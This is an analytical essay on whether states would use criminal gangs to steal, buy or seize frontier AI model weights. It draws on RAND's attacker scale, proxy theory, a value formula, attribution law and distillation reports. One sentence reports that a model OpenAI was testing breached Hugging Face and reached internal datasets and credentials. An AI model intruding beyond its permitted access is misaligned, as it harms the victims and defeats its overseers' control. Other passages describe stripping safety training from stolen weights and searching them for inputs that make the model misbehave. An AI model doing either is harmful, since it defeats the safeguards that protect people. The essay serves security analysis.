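# Whether states would use criminal groups to steal frontier AI model weights

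## The weights, the groups and the record so far

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Training produces very large files containing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of those files and enough computing power can run the model without its developer, which makes the files an obvious target for foreign governments. A government could use its own intelligence service to steal them, or it could get them through criminals by ordering a theft, buying the weights after a theft, or taking them from the thieves. There is very little direct evidence on whether a government would do any of this, so most conclusions rest on comparisons with other thefts and with other groups that governments have hired.

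### What a thief gets

A language model uses arithmetic to predict the next piece of a text. Software splits the user's text into tokens (fragments of about three quarters of a word), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers of multiplication and addition. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. The weights are the numbers the software multiplies by. They start out random, so the output is noise. During training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with real text, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. When training stops, the weights hold everything the model has learned.

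A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. To run a stolen model, an attacker also needs only computing power for inference (the running of a finished model) and the architecture, the plan of layers and connections into which the weights fit. RAND estimated the price of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024, but that figure is of little use for estimating the hardware a government would need to serve a model to thousands of people at once. Many engineers know the architecture from memory, and an attacker might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

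A developer cannot undo the theft of model weights the way a company can change a stolen password. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft for months, and it cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computers. Its user monitoring, filters and power to close accounts work only on its own servers. The stolen model keeps any training to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds the weights can remove that training by training the model further. Finding one copy doesn't show whether others exist. RAND estimates that a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, which is a lot to move out of a guarded network but very little to store. The stolen model loses value only as newer models overtake it.

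People sometimes use "stealing a model" to describe acts that don't involve taking its weights. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Those attackers can use a running model only until its owner shuts them out. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, copies some of the capability but not the weights.

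### Gangs, brokers, contractors and services

Extortion groups steal data, or lock it with ransomware, and demand payment. They rarely do the whole job alone. *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (2025) describes many specialists in this trade, including ransomware operators, money launderers and support staff who help victims pay. Initial access brokers are also among these specialists. They get the first foothold in a victim's network, such as a stolen login, and sell it, which saves the buyer time and effort.

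INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, cites February 2025 Google research on criminal marketplaces where sellers offer leaked data, logins stolen by malware, and initial access to networks. State groups also use these markets, for espionage and financial gain.

Hack-for-hire contractors sell intrusion as a service, and some of them are hard to tell from a government department. Mannan, in *Projecting Power*, gives the example of Dark Matter, a private company in the United Arab Emirates that hired former employees of the American NSA and CIA and went after foreign ministries. Chosun Expo stood closer still to its government. According to an American criminal complaint that Mannan summarises, the company was a front for North Korea. It did ordinary programming for paying customers, a political attaché watched over its staff, and it employed one of the men accused over the 2016 attempt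 to take nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank. (The thieves got $81 million.)

Intelligence services themselves have large teams and, as *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes, deniable networks from which to launch attacks. They also have legal protection in their own country, which a gang has only as long as someone in power finds it convenient.

### How capable each of them is

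RAND's study includes a five-step scale of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, that is now commonly used to discuss who might steal weights. RAND defines each step by an upper limit on the people, time and money behind one operation, and by what the attackers already have when they start.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | In hand beforehand | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers |
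| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professionals; good groups on low-priority work |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for insiders, access | World-renowned criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
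| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | A handful of operations by the most capable states |

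The best criminal syndicates belong at OC3 and the leading cyber states at OC4 and OC5. But the scale rates operations, so the same organisation can appear at more than one level. A skilled gang is running an OC1 operation when it attacks targets indiscriminately across the internet. A leading state routinely runs OC4 operations (RAND estimates that the top nations can run more than 100 a year) and reserves OC5 operations for its few highest priorities.

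Most gangs never reach OC3. The security company Trend Micro found that most criminal businesses are small, with one to five people and annual revenue under $500,000. A typical small one has a team leader, a coder, a network administrator and someone in a support role. Medium ones have 6 to 49 people and revenue of up to $50 million, and large ones exceed both figures. The comparison with RAND's OC3, set at ten people and $1 million, is loose because RAND's figure is the budget for one operation, not annual revenue. Still, the gangs that could seriously try to steal from a frontier developer must be a small fraction of the total.

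How far capable criminal groups trail states depends on the method of attack. RAND consulted experts on 38 methods and scored each category of attacker on each one, from 1 (at most a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 percent). Capable criminal groups (OC3) score 5 at tricking employees and at widening access they already have, as do both kinds of state operation (OC4 and OC5). At finding a single zero-day, a software flaw still unknown to the vendor, they score 4 and the states score 5. They also score 4 at bribery and extortion, the same as OC4. The gap is wider for methods that require patience or state power. For placing the attacker's own candidate in a job at the target, OC3 scores 1, OC4 scores 3 and OC5 scores 5. For wiretaps, the scores are 2, 4 and 5.

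These scores suggest that a state would lose little by using a skilled gang for the ordinary ways into a network, but they have limits. They assume an average technology company with basic security, and a frontier developer should be a harder target. Each score also reflects the actor in the category who is best at the method, which at OC3 may be a disgruntled employee rather than a gang. RAND presents the scores as a rough centre of expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about states.

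The scale also leaves out whom the attackers work for. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) summarises it as a combination of headcount, knowledge, infrastructure, money and time. A state-backed gang does not fit neatly into one level. It may have OC4 money and protection from prosecution but lack the hundred specialists and the wiretaps. It may also have bought a foothold in the target's network, whereas RAND's definition of an external OC3 group assumes no access at the start. Each of RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, is meant to stop attackers at the OC level with the same number, so a developer choosing a security level cannot assume that criminals are OC3 when a state backs them.

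### Three routes from the thieves to the state

What separates the routes is the moment at which the state becomes involved. From that follow what it pays for and what it knows.

In commissioning, the state gets involved before the theft. It names the target, or at least the kind of thing it wants, and gives the gang cash, tools, information or a promise to leave it alone in return for an attempt. The state loses some of what it gave if the attempt fails. It knows that a theft is coming and may have a say in how the gang carries it out.

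A state that buys stolen weights does so after they have left the victim's network, and it bears none of the cost of failed attempts. Because it had no part in planning the theft and may first hear of it from the seller, it has to find out exactly what is for sale and who else has a copy.

A state that seizes stolen weights pays the thieves nothing. It arrests them, compels them by law to hand over the weights, or hacks them, and pays only for the police and intelligence work. How much it knows about the theft beforehand depends on how closely it watches its criminals. An intelligence service that reads a gang's messages might follow the theft as it happens.

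Some similar cases fall outside all of these. A state that disguises its own break-in as the work of a gang has not used criminals. If a state buys a stolen login from a broker and then takes the weights itself, it has used criminals only to gain access, and the theft is still the state's. Given the markets that INSS describes, buying access this way may well be the most common form of cooperation between states and criminals.

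*Cyber Mercenaries* (Maurer, 2018), the best-known account of how states deal with hackers, classifies these relationships differently, by how tightly a government controls the groups that act for its benefit. It covers the United States, Iran, Syria, Russia and China. Maurer calls such groups proxies. His definition, which Weber (2018) quotes in *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations*, includes any intermediary whose offensive operation is "enabled knowingly, actively or passively, by a beneficiary."

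Maurer distinguishes three relationships between states and their proxies. In delegation, the state directs the proxy and keeps effective control over it. His example is the American government and its contractors, which it screens, monitors and sometimes houses in the same building as its own staff. In orchestration, the state gives money, intelligence or logistical support to a group that already shares its aims, but has less control over it. Iran did this from 2012 with students who had previously hacked independently. In sanctioning, used here to mean permitting, the state knows what the group is doing and lets it continue. Maurer includes Russia's attitude in 2007, when a pro-Russian youth movement knocked Estonian banks, newspapers and government sites offline in a dispute over a Soviet-era statue.

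As Mannan stresses, these are regions on a spectrum, and governments move along it. According to Maurer, China moved from sanctioning under Jiang Zemin to orchestration under Hu Jintao and then to delegation under Xi Jinping.

Maurer's relationships do not correspond one-to-one with the three routes. Commissioning will usually involve delegation, though a state could also orchestrate a theft by equipping a gang that already wanted the weights. A state that buys from strangers has no proxy in Maurer's sense, because it did nothing to enable them. If it buys from a gang it has knowingly sheltered for years, it has also sanctioned the gang's operations. A state that seizes the weights acts against the thieves, though it may have tolerated them until they stole something it wanted.

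### Two hard cases

Suppose that a gang steals a model's weights purely because it expects some agency to pay for them, but no agency has asked for the theft or knows of it. This counts as buying rather than commissioning, because the distinction depends on the state's conduct, not the gang's motive, and the state did nothing before the theft.

The theft counts as commissioned, however, if the agency had let it be known, perhaps through a middleman, that it would pay well for these particular files. This holds even if the agency never learns who took up the offer, because it made the offer before the theft and in order to bring it about. An intermediate case is a state that has bought stolen weights once and said nothing about future purchases. If a gang later steals weights in the hope of selling them to that state, the case still counts as buying, although the earlier purchase may have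 encouraged the gang much as an open bounty would. The distinction is clear enough on paper, but a state could get most of the benefit of commissioning thefts while only buying what was stolen.

The other awkward case is an intelligence officer who helps a gang steal weights for extra income, because it is unclear whether the state has taken part. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* mentions criminal organisations made up partly of moonlighting state hackers, and Weber describes the boundary between the cyber experts of the FSB, Russia's security service, and the criminal underground as fluid.

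It depends on what his superiors told him and what they knew. If they sent him to direct the gang, the state commissioned the theft and he was its handler. If he was working for himself, the theft was an ordinary crime until the weights reached his agency, and then it matters whether the agency paid for them or ordered him to hand them over. If his superiors knew about the second job and did nothing to stop it, they sanctioned the theft in Maurer's sense, regardless of what happened to the weights later.

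All of these versions could involve the same tools, the same habits and perhaps the same operator, and so leave the same traces on the victim's network. The facts that distinguish them are held inside the agency. The definitions are therefore useful for reasoning about what a state would prefer, but much less useful for working out from the victim's side which route was used.

### What has actually happened

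As of late October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone breaking in to steal a frontier model's weights, whether for a state, a gang or both. There is more evidence of attackers using AI systems than of attackers stealing them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, cites security analyses in which AI companies report that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools to help with their intrusions.

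In February 2026 Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* reported that the company's analysts had seen no direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by advanced persistent threats. This is the industry's name for patient, well-resourced intruders, most of them state groups. The analysts had frequently seen private companies try to extract models. Google treats these attempts as distillation attacks and intellectual property theft, but they do not involve taking the weight files.

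The closest things to a precedent are leaks. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time got out irreversibly, citing a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Both leaked through people who already had the files, so they confirm that leaked weights can't be recovered but don't show whether an intruder could reach them. AI companies have suffered other kinds of intrusion, including thefts of code and data. In July 2026 an intruder reached internal datasets and credentials at the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026) identified the intruder as a model that OpenAI was testing.

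The absence of known cases is only weak evidence that states haven't already stolen weights themselves. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND adds that most advanced persistent threats go undiscovered for years. Google could report only what it had noticed. The absence is stronger evidence against purely criminal theft, because an extortion group has to tell its victim what it took before it can demand money, and it usually threatens to make the theft public, though a victim might pay and keep quiet. A gang that stole weights for a secret buyer would have no reason to tell anybody, so its theft could stay as well hidden as a state's.

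## What stolen weights are worth to a state

A stolen model is worth only what it adds to the models a government can already use. Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download (open-weight models), and a government can rent many of the others through a middleman. The cost of training a model is therefore a poor guide to what a thief would gain, because a free model may be almost as good.

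### Uses

A government that holds the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which he calls hastily written, gives mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development as examples of what an attacker might then do.

Stolen weights would also give a government privacy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user, probably linked to China's army, who loaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu into what looked like Kimi, a Chinese model, to check whether one person was behaving abnormally. Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, was secretly forwarding requests to Claude, so the data went to Anthropic, an American company. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, did the same with requests from someone handling a Russian defence agency's data, which exposed live credentials for a government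 database. A government could avoid this by running a stolen model on its own machines, but it could also do so with an open-weight model, so privacy is a reason to steal only if the open models aren't good enough for the job.

Banerjee sees more value in a model that its developer uses internally but hasn't released. His example is an imaginary GPT-8 that makes AI research five times faster. Two months with such a model would give a government ten months' worth of research, and it would keep the results after the model went out of date. The fivefold figure is invented. A country short of chips would get less, because much of AI research consists of running experiments, and a model that proposes them faster doesn't supply the hardware to run them. Stealing a released model would help much less, because rivals can already use it. Anthropic, for example, found Alibaba using Claude through fraudulent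 accounts to build training environments and research new architectures.

A state could also study the stolen model for weaknesses. An attacker with an ordinary subscription can only try inputs and look at the answers, and the developer may notice. An attacker with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input shifts the output, and refine the input until the model misbehaves, without the developer noticing. This would matter if a rival's armed forces or large companies relied on the same model. The work needs few chips, and it stays useful for as long as the rival keeps using the model, even if better ones have come out. Filters on the developer's servers might still block some inputs that work on the stolen copy.

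Banerjee doubts that a state could make money from stolen weights. A state such as Russia couldn't match OpenAI's prices if it offered the stolen model to the public, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. It might also reveal the theft, because a developer can train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase and then try the passphrase on a suspicious service. Banerjee is also unsure whether selling the weights to other governments would be profitable, partly because open-weight models may be almost as capable.

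He also thinks that an attacker would learn little about how the developer trained the model, because the weights reveal the architecture and not much else. The exception is a model trained on the developer's internal documents, which the thief could ask about its training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, goes slightly further and notes that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. Either way, a government that mainly wants to learn how to build such models would gain more from stealing other things.

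### Lead, time and computing power

The value of stolen weights depends on how far the model is ahead of the best one the state can already run, and on how long that lead lasts. Let L be the number of months from the theft until the state could have run an equally good model without the stolen weights, and let d be the number of months it needs to get the stolen files working. If the state's alternatives improve at a steady pace, the stolen model's lead on its first working day is L − d months of progress, and it shrinks to zero over the next L − d months. The average lead over that period is half the starting lead, so the average lead multiplied by its duration is (L − d)²/2.

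Computing power limits this. If u is the share of the intended work that the state's chips can handle, from 0 to 1, then the value is:

V = u × (L − d)² / 2

The table compares a model stolen on the day of its release with the same model stolen two months earlier. It assumes that the best open-weight models are four months behind the frontier (Banerjee allows that the gap could be only a couple of months) and that the state has all the chips it needs. The units are arbitrary and serve only for comparison.

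| Months needed to get the model working | Value if stolen on release day | Value if stolen two months before release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 18 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |

The two extra months more than double the model's value to a state that can use it at once, and quadruple its value to a state that needs two months to set it up. If the open models are only two months behind, a state that needs two months to set up a released model gets nothing.

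Suppose also that a leading model typically stays in first place for about seven weeks before another developer overtakes it. A government that steals it on release day then has the best public model for seven weeks, followed by about ten weeks in which the stolen model is better only than the free ones. RAND allows a year for a standard state operation. Even one that took six months would outlast the lead of whichever model was on top when it began. A state would do better to aim for lasting access to the developer's storage and take the newest model it finds there.

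This calculation's weakest assumption is that all progress is equally useful. A government may want one particular ability, such as finding software flaws, which the open models could still lack after catching up on average. The formula also leaves out research results, which outlast the lead, and the search for weaknesses, which hardly depends on the lead.

### Distillation as a substitute

The best model a state can already run depends partly on what its own companies can copy. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American frontier models since at least late 2024. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy and believe it greatly shortens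 development and reduces its cost.

The agencies also write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered the campaigns. Some of the details also need caution. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

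Anthropic published its own figures in the same month. It accused seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

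At its peak, Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic made the attributions itself and competes with all five companies, but the agencies name four of the same five.

For a released model, distillation gives a state much of what it would want from the weights. The copy doesn't inherit the original's safeguards, and the state's own companies know how they built it and can keep improving it. Nobody has to break into a guarded network. But the state needs companies that can train a good model, and a government without them would find the finished weights more attractive.

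Developers can also make copying harder. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results. Its staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they judged less well protected. But the three agencies report that Moonshot obtained significant amounts of Fable data for training Kimi K3.

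A company has to query a model to distil it. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. A state that wants the abilities of a model like these can't get them through a few thousand fake accounts, so it has far fewer alternatives to stealing the weights.

### Stealing the know-how instead

A government with capable AI companies may value the methods for making new models more than any one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who call these methods algorithmic insights, argue that a thief can use weights immediately, whereas a good training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. They cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The thief still needs chips, data and engineers to use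 a method.

Methods are also easier to steal than weights. They exist in code, documents, emails and people's heads, and some are short enough to pass on in conversation. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that attackers at every level, from OC1 to OC5, could feasibly get them through people rather than computers.

A hacking group that Google calls UNC6508 tried to obtain research by intercepting emails. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) traces the group's earliest known break-in to September 2023, at a North American medical research institution. The group collected logins there for more than a year, then used them to take over an administrator's account and set up a rule that silently forwarded certain emails to a Gmail address. The rule looked for nearly 150 terms, according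 to iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities*, and the group's interests included AI as well as military strategy, drones, cyber warfare and medicine.

Whitsell and colleagues link the group to China and find that its priorities match the Chinese state's. Beijing regularly denies carrying out such hacking. The analysts don't report what AI material the group obtained, and the victims they describe are medical institutions rather than AI developers. The case is good evidence that a group with a state's interests will wait a long time for research, including AI research. It is weak evidence about weights, because an email rule that collects plans and results very well would be useless for moving terabytes.

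Prosecutors alleged that Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who already had access to confidential files, uploaded more than 1,000 of them to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The files concerned Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

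In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and in September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day. The US government later sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess reported in October (*US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding is appealing his conviction.

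On the evidence so far, Ding was an insider who stole to further his own business prospects, but a state could still have benefited. Mint reports that he applied to a Chinese government-backed programme that offers funding to attract technology talent. A government that funds such founders may receive stolen know-how without asking for it or knowing where it came from.

### When a theft is worth the risk

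A government comparing these options should attempt to steal weights only if:

p × V > C + q × R

Here p is the chance of getting a working copy, V is the value of that copy, C is the cost of the attempt, q is the chance that the victim's government identifies who was responsible, and R is the damage its response would do. Nobody outside a government could estimate these numbers with any confidence, and perhaps nobody inside one could either. But V has to be fairly large for the attempt to be worthwhile, because even a cheap operation carries some risk of exposure.

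For most released models, V probably isn't large enough to justify theft. A state with strong AI companies can distil the models, and other states can make do with open-weight models that are a few months behind. The exceptions are states that want to find weaknesses in a system a rival depends on, and states that need a capability that the developer's safeguards block for both customers and anyone distilling the model.

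An unreleased model could be worth far more, especially if it speeds up AI research. To get that value, the state would have to start using it well before a comparable model became available, have enough chips for the intended work, and keep its use private. Banerjee also says a discovered theft might make developers tighten their security so much that attackers get only one chance, though he wouldn't be surprised if they got many. A government that expected only one chance would have good reason to save it for a sufficiently valuable model.

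Using criminals would change p, C and q, and perhaps how soon the state got the model. It wouldn't change what the state could have run without the theft. A model that the state could soon match by distillation or a free download is therefore a poor target, whether the thief is a gang or an intelligence service.

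## How much deniability a criminal group provides

When a state decides whether a theft is worth the risk, using a gang matters mainly because it may lower q, the chance that the victim's government identifies the state, and R, the damage done by that government's response. People tend to call both effects deniability. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty, which is how hard it is to tell who carried out an attack, from deniability, which is whether the attacker has created the political conditions to deny it. Deniability in this sense can exist even when everyone knows the truth. Iran, for example, denied involvement in the 2019 attacks on Saudi oil facilities despite video evidence. Uncertainty lowers q, while deniability can lower R even when q is close to 1.

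### Three audiences

A state that uses a criminal group may want to deceive the victim, the public and the courts, or rival intelligence services. The victim sees its own logs and whatever the intruders left behind. It mostly wants to remove the intruders and learn what they took, so it may not investigate closely who they worked for.

The British think tank Chatham House (2026) distinguishes technical attribution (tracing an intrusion through the intruders' malware, servers and habits), political attribution (one government publicly blaming another) and legal attribution (establishing that a state is responsible under international law). The public and the courts see only the evidence that someone chooses to disclose, and governments often can't publish their technical evidence without exposing intelligence sources. A denial can therefore remain plausible to the public long after officials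 have stopped believing it.

Intelligence services can use intercepted messages and informants, and they don't need proof that would satisfy a judge. Maurer wrote for Good Authority in 2018 that for the American government, attribution had become a question of how long it would take and whether to disclose the result. One of his examples was a 22-year-old Canadian hacker who had pleaded guilty to working with two officers of Russia's FSB. Maurer also noted that attackers can be careless when they have little to fear, so a state that stole weights more carefully might hide its role better than these cases suggest. Still, for thefts from most frontier developers, American intelligence services are the ones a state would most need to deceive, and they are probably the hardest to fool.

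### The usual argument, step by step

The Cipher Brief quotes Rob Dannenberg, a former head of security at Goldman Sachs, who counts plausible deniability, low cost and "little chance of political blowback" among the advantages of proxies. Applied to stolen weights, the argument goes like this:

1. An intrusion by criminals looks criminal.
2. Investigators who find criminals stop there.
3. Without proof of a state's involvement, the victim's government doesn't retaliate against a state.
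4. So the state escapes the cost of the theft.

A real gang brings its own malware, servers and habits, so its intrusion should look more convincingly criminal than one by a state imitating a gang. But investigators may find it odd if the gang ignores customer records and spends months working towards a model's weights, since people who want a quick payment don't behave that way. They may also find any special tools the state supplied.

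Many victims probably stop investigating once they have removed the intruders, because finding out who paid them is expensive and doesn't repair the damage. Governments are more persistent. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the domains of QScan, a scanning platform, and QTRouter, a relay for disguising traffic. According to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), the contractors who built them worked for a Nanjing company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. American investigators had traced the tools to the contractors and then to their customers. But the group had been operating since May 2018. Stolen weights lose much of their value within months, so a state might be content with a cover story that lasted a year.

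It is less clear that a lack of proof prevents retaliation. Canfil (2016), in *Honing Cyber Attribution*, observes that governments haven't seemed reluctant to blame suspected attackers, whether or not they have met the legal burden of proof. Chatham House points out that governments can impose sanctions, expel diplomats and prosecute identifiable individuals without showing that a state is legally responsible. Ordinary citizens don't seem to insist on proof either. Williamson (2023), in *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?*, ran experiments in three surveys, asking Americans about hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. Using proxies made only a modest difference. Respondents blamed the sponsoring state less, but they were no less willing to retaliate against the proxy than they would have been to retaliate against its sponsor.

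Sukin and Hedgecock tested whether a state avoids retaliation when it sponsors an attack by another group. They gave 735 cadets at the US Military Academy a short account of an attack in Somalia that caused casualties among American soldiers and Somali civilians. They randomly varied whether the attackers were the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor, and whether the attack was armed or cyber. Each cadet picked a response from a list that ranged from doing nothing to an armed strike on a state.

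Cadets chose to escalate more often when insurgents were responsible (27.5 percent) than when the Iranian army was (13.5 percent). Escalating meant going from cyber means to armed force or from a proxy to its sponsor. But only 7 percent favoured an armed attack on Iran after an attack by insurgents it sponsored, compared with 27 percent after an attack by its army. Doubt about the connection doesn't explain this difference, since 71 percent of the cadets who read about the sponsored insurgents thought that their ties to Iran were strong.

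The finding about escalation partly reflects the list of options, which leaves less room to escalate a response to an attack by a state. Sukin and Hedgecock found that the answers differed systematically from random choice. A bigger problem is that cadets are more hawkish than civilians and were reacting to a lethal attack, whereas a theft of weights has no casualties, so the percentages don't apply to weight theft. The drop from 27 to 7 percent is more useful because it suggests that using a proxy can reduce the punishment even when the people choosing the punishment know who is behind the proxy.

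### What criminal markings should do to suspicion

An illustrative calculation shows how much weight an investigator should put on the look of an intrusion. All of its figures are invented. Suppose that the investigator starts with a 10 percent chance that a state is behind an intrusion at an AI developer, and then finds criminal markings, such as malware that a known ransomware group uses. If 30 percent of state-backed intrusions would have such markings and 95 percent of the others would, Bayes' rule gives:

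P(state | markings) = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 3.4%

Then a month goes by with no ransom demand and no sign of the files for sale. Suppose that 90 percent of state-backed intrusions would be this quiet, but only 10 percent of the others:

P(state | markings and silence) = (0.034 × 0.90) / (0.034 × 0.90 + 0.966 × 0.10) ≈ 24%

The investigator now suspects state involvement more than before finding the markings, because a quiet month is nine times as likely if a state is involved, while criminal markings are only about three times as likely if no state is.

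The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row after the first changes one of them.

| Assumption | Chance of a state after the markings | Chance after a quiet month |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3% | 24% |
| 95% of state-backed intrusions have criminal markings | 10% | 50% |
| Only 30% of state-backed intrusions stay quiet | 3% | 10% |
| 40% of ordinary criminal intrusions stay quiet | 3% | 7% |

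If states regularly used gangs, signs of criminal involvement would be almost as common in state-backed intrusions as in others, and investigators would learn to ignore those signs when judging whether a state was responsible. Each state that used a gang would therefore reduce the deniability available to the next one.

A state could make the intrusion less suspicious by having the gang send a ransom demand. But the developer would then learn that its weights were gone, when it might never have noticed a silent theft. The last row allows for gangs that keep quiet for their own reasons, perhaps because they are looking for a private buyer. A victim can't see a private sale, so 10 percent may well be too low for ordinary criminals. The calculation also assumes that the markings and the silence are independent of each other, given whether a state is involved. That is doubtful for a gang that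 has been told how to behave.

### The legal tests

International law leaves a state that uses criminals considerable room to deny responsibility. The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission drafted in 2001. They aren't binding, but many lawyers treat them as a rough statement of customary law. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs (Article 4) and of anyone its law empowers to exercise governmental authority (Article 5), but neither rule covers an ordinary gang.

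That leaves Article 8, which covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. As Chatham House explains, the International Court of Justice requires "effective control". Funding a group, suggesting targets or maintaining a general relationship of dependence and support is not enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test, "overall control", but it was dealing with organised groups in an armed conflict.

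Under Article 8, a government isn't responsible for what a gang steals just because it knows about the gang, benefits from its work and declines to arrest anyone. Chatham House thinks large Russia-based ransomware groups such as LockBit would be unlikely to meet the article's test, though this depends on the facts of each case.

If a state orders a gang to break into a named developer and copy its weights, the theft is legally the state's own under Article 8, provided someone can prove the order. If the state only spreads the word that it would pay well for those weights, it has arguably just suggested a target and offered money, so it may escape Article 8 even though it has in practice commissioned the theft. Buying or seizing the weights afterwards doesn't make the state responsible for the original break-in unless it acknowledges the break-in and adopts it as its own (Article 11), which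 a secret buyer would not do.

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* notes that people usually hold states accountable for what comes out of their territory, with some important exceptions. The nearest legal equivalent is due diligence. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. According to Chatham House, most states that have published their views on international law in cyberspace consider this a binding duty, but the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand don't accept it as customary law. The American government would therefore have trouble invoking due diligence, the rule that best fits a state sheltering a criminal group.

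Legal deniability may matter less than it seems to. Chatham House reports that no state has explicitly tied a public attribution to a breach of international law. Governments need legal attribution mainly to justify countermeasures, which are acts that would be unlawful if they weren't a response to another state's unlawful act. It is also unclear whether copying a company's files breaks international law, since the examples states give of unlawful operations tend to be attacks on elections and other critical infrastructure. If a theft by the state's own intelligence service would have no legal consequences, the state gains little legally by using a criminal group instead.

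### Whether proxies still pay

Canfil later argued in *The illogic of plausible deniability*, a 2022 article in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*, that using proxies may no longer be worthwhile. *Honing Cyber Attribution* already gives a strong reason to think so. When a state gives a group more help, the group is more likely to succeed, but the state becomes more responsible and easier to link to the group. If the target is well defended, the group may need so much help that the state would do better to carry out the operation itself.

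Canfil argues that the bargain depends on how skilled the hackers are and how much they sympathise with the government. If they are skilled and sympathetic, the state only has to refrain from prosecuting them. If they are skilled but indifferent or hostile, the state has to bribe or threaten them, which makes its responsibility easier to establish. States with money but little hacking expertise of their own are an exception, because they may have no better option than to hire someone.

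Criminal groups seem poorly suited to giving a state deniability when the target is a frontier developer's weights. The weights are hard to steal and extortion groups work for money, so the state would probably have to provide both payment and technical help.

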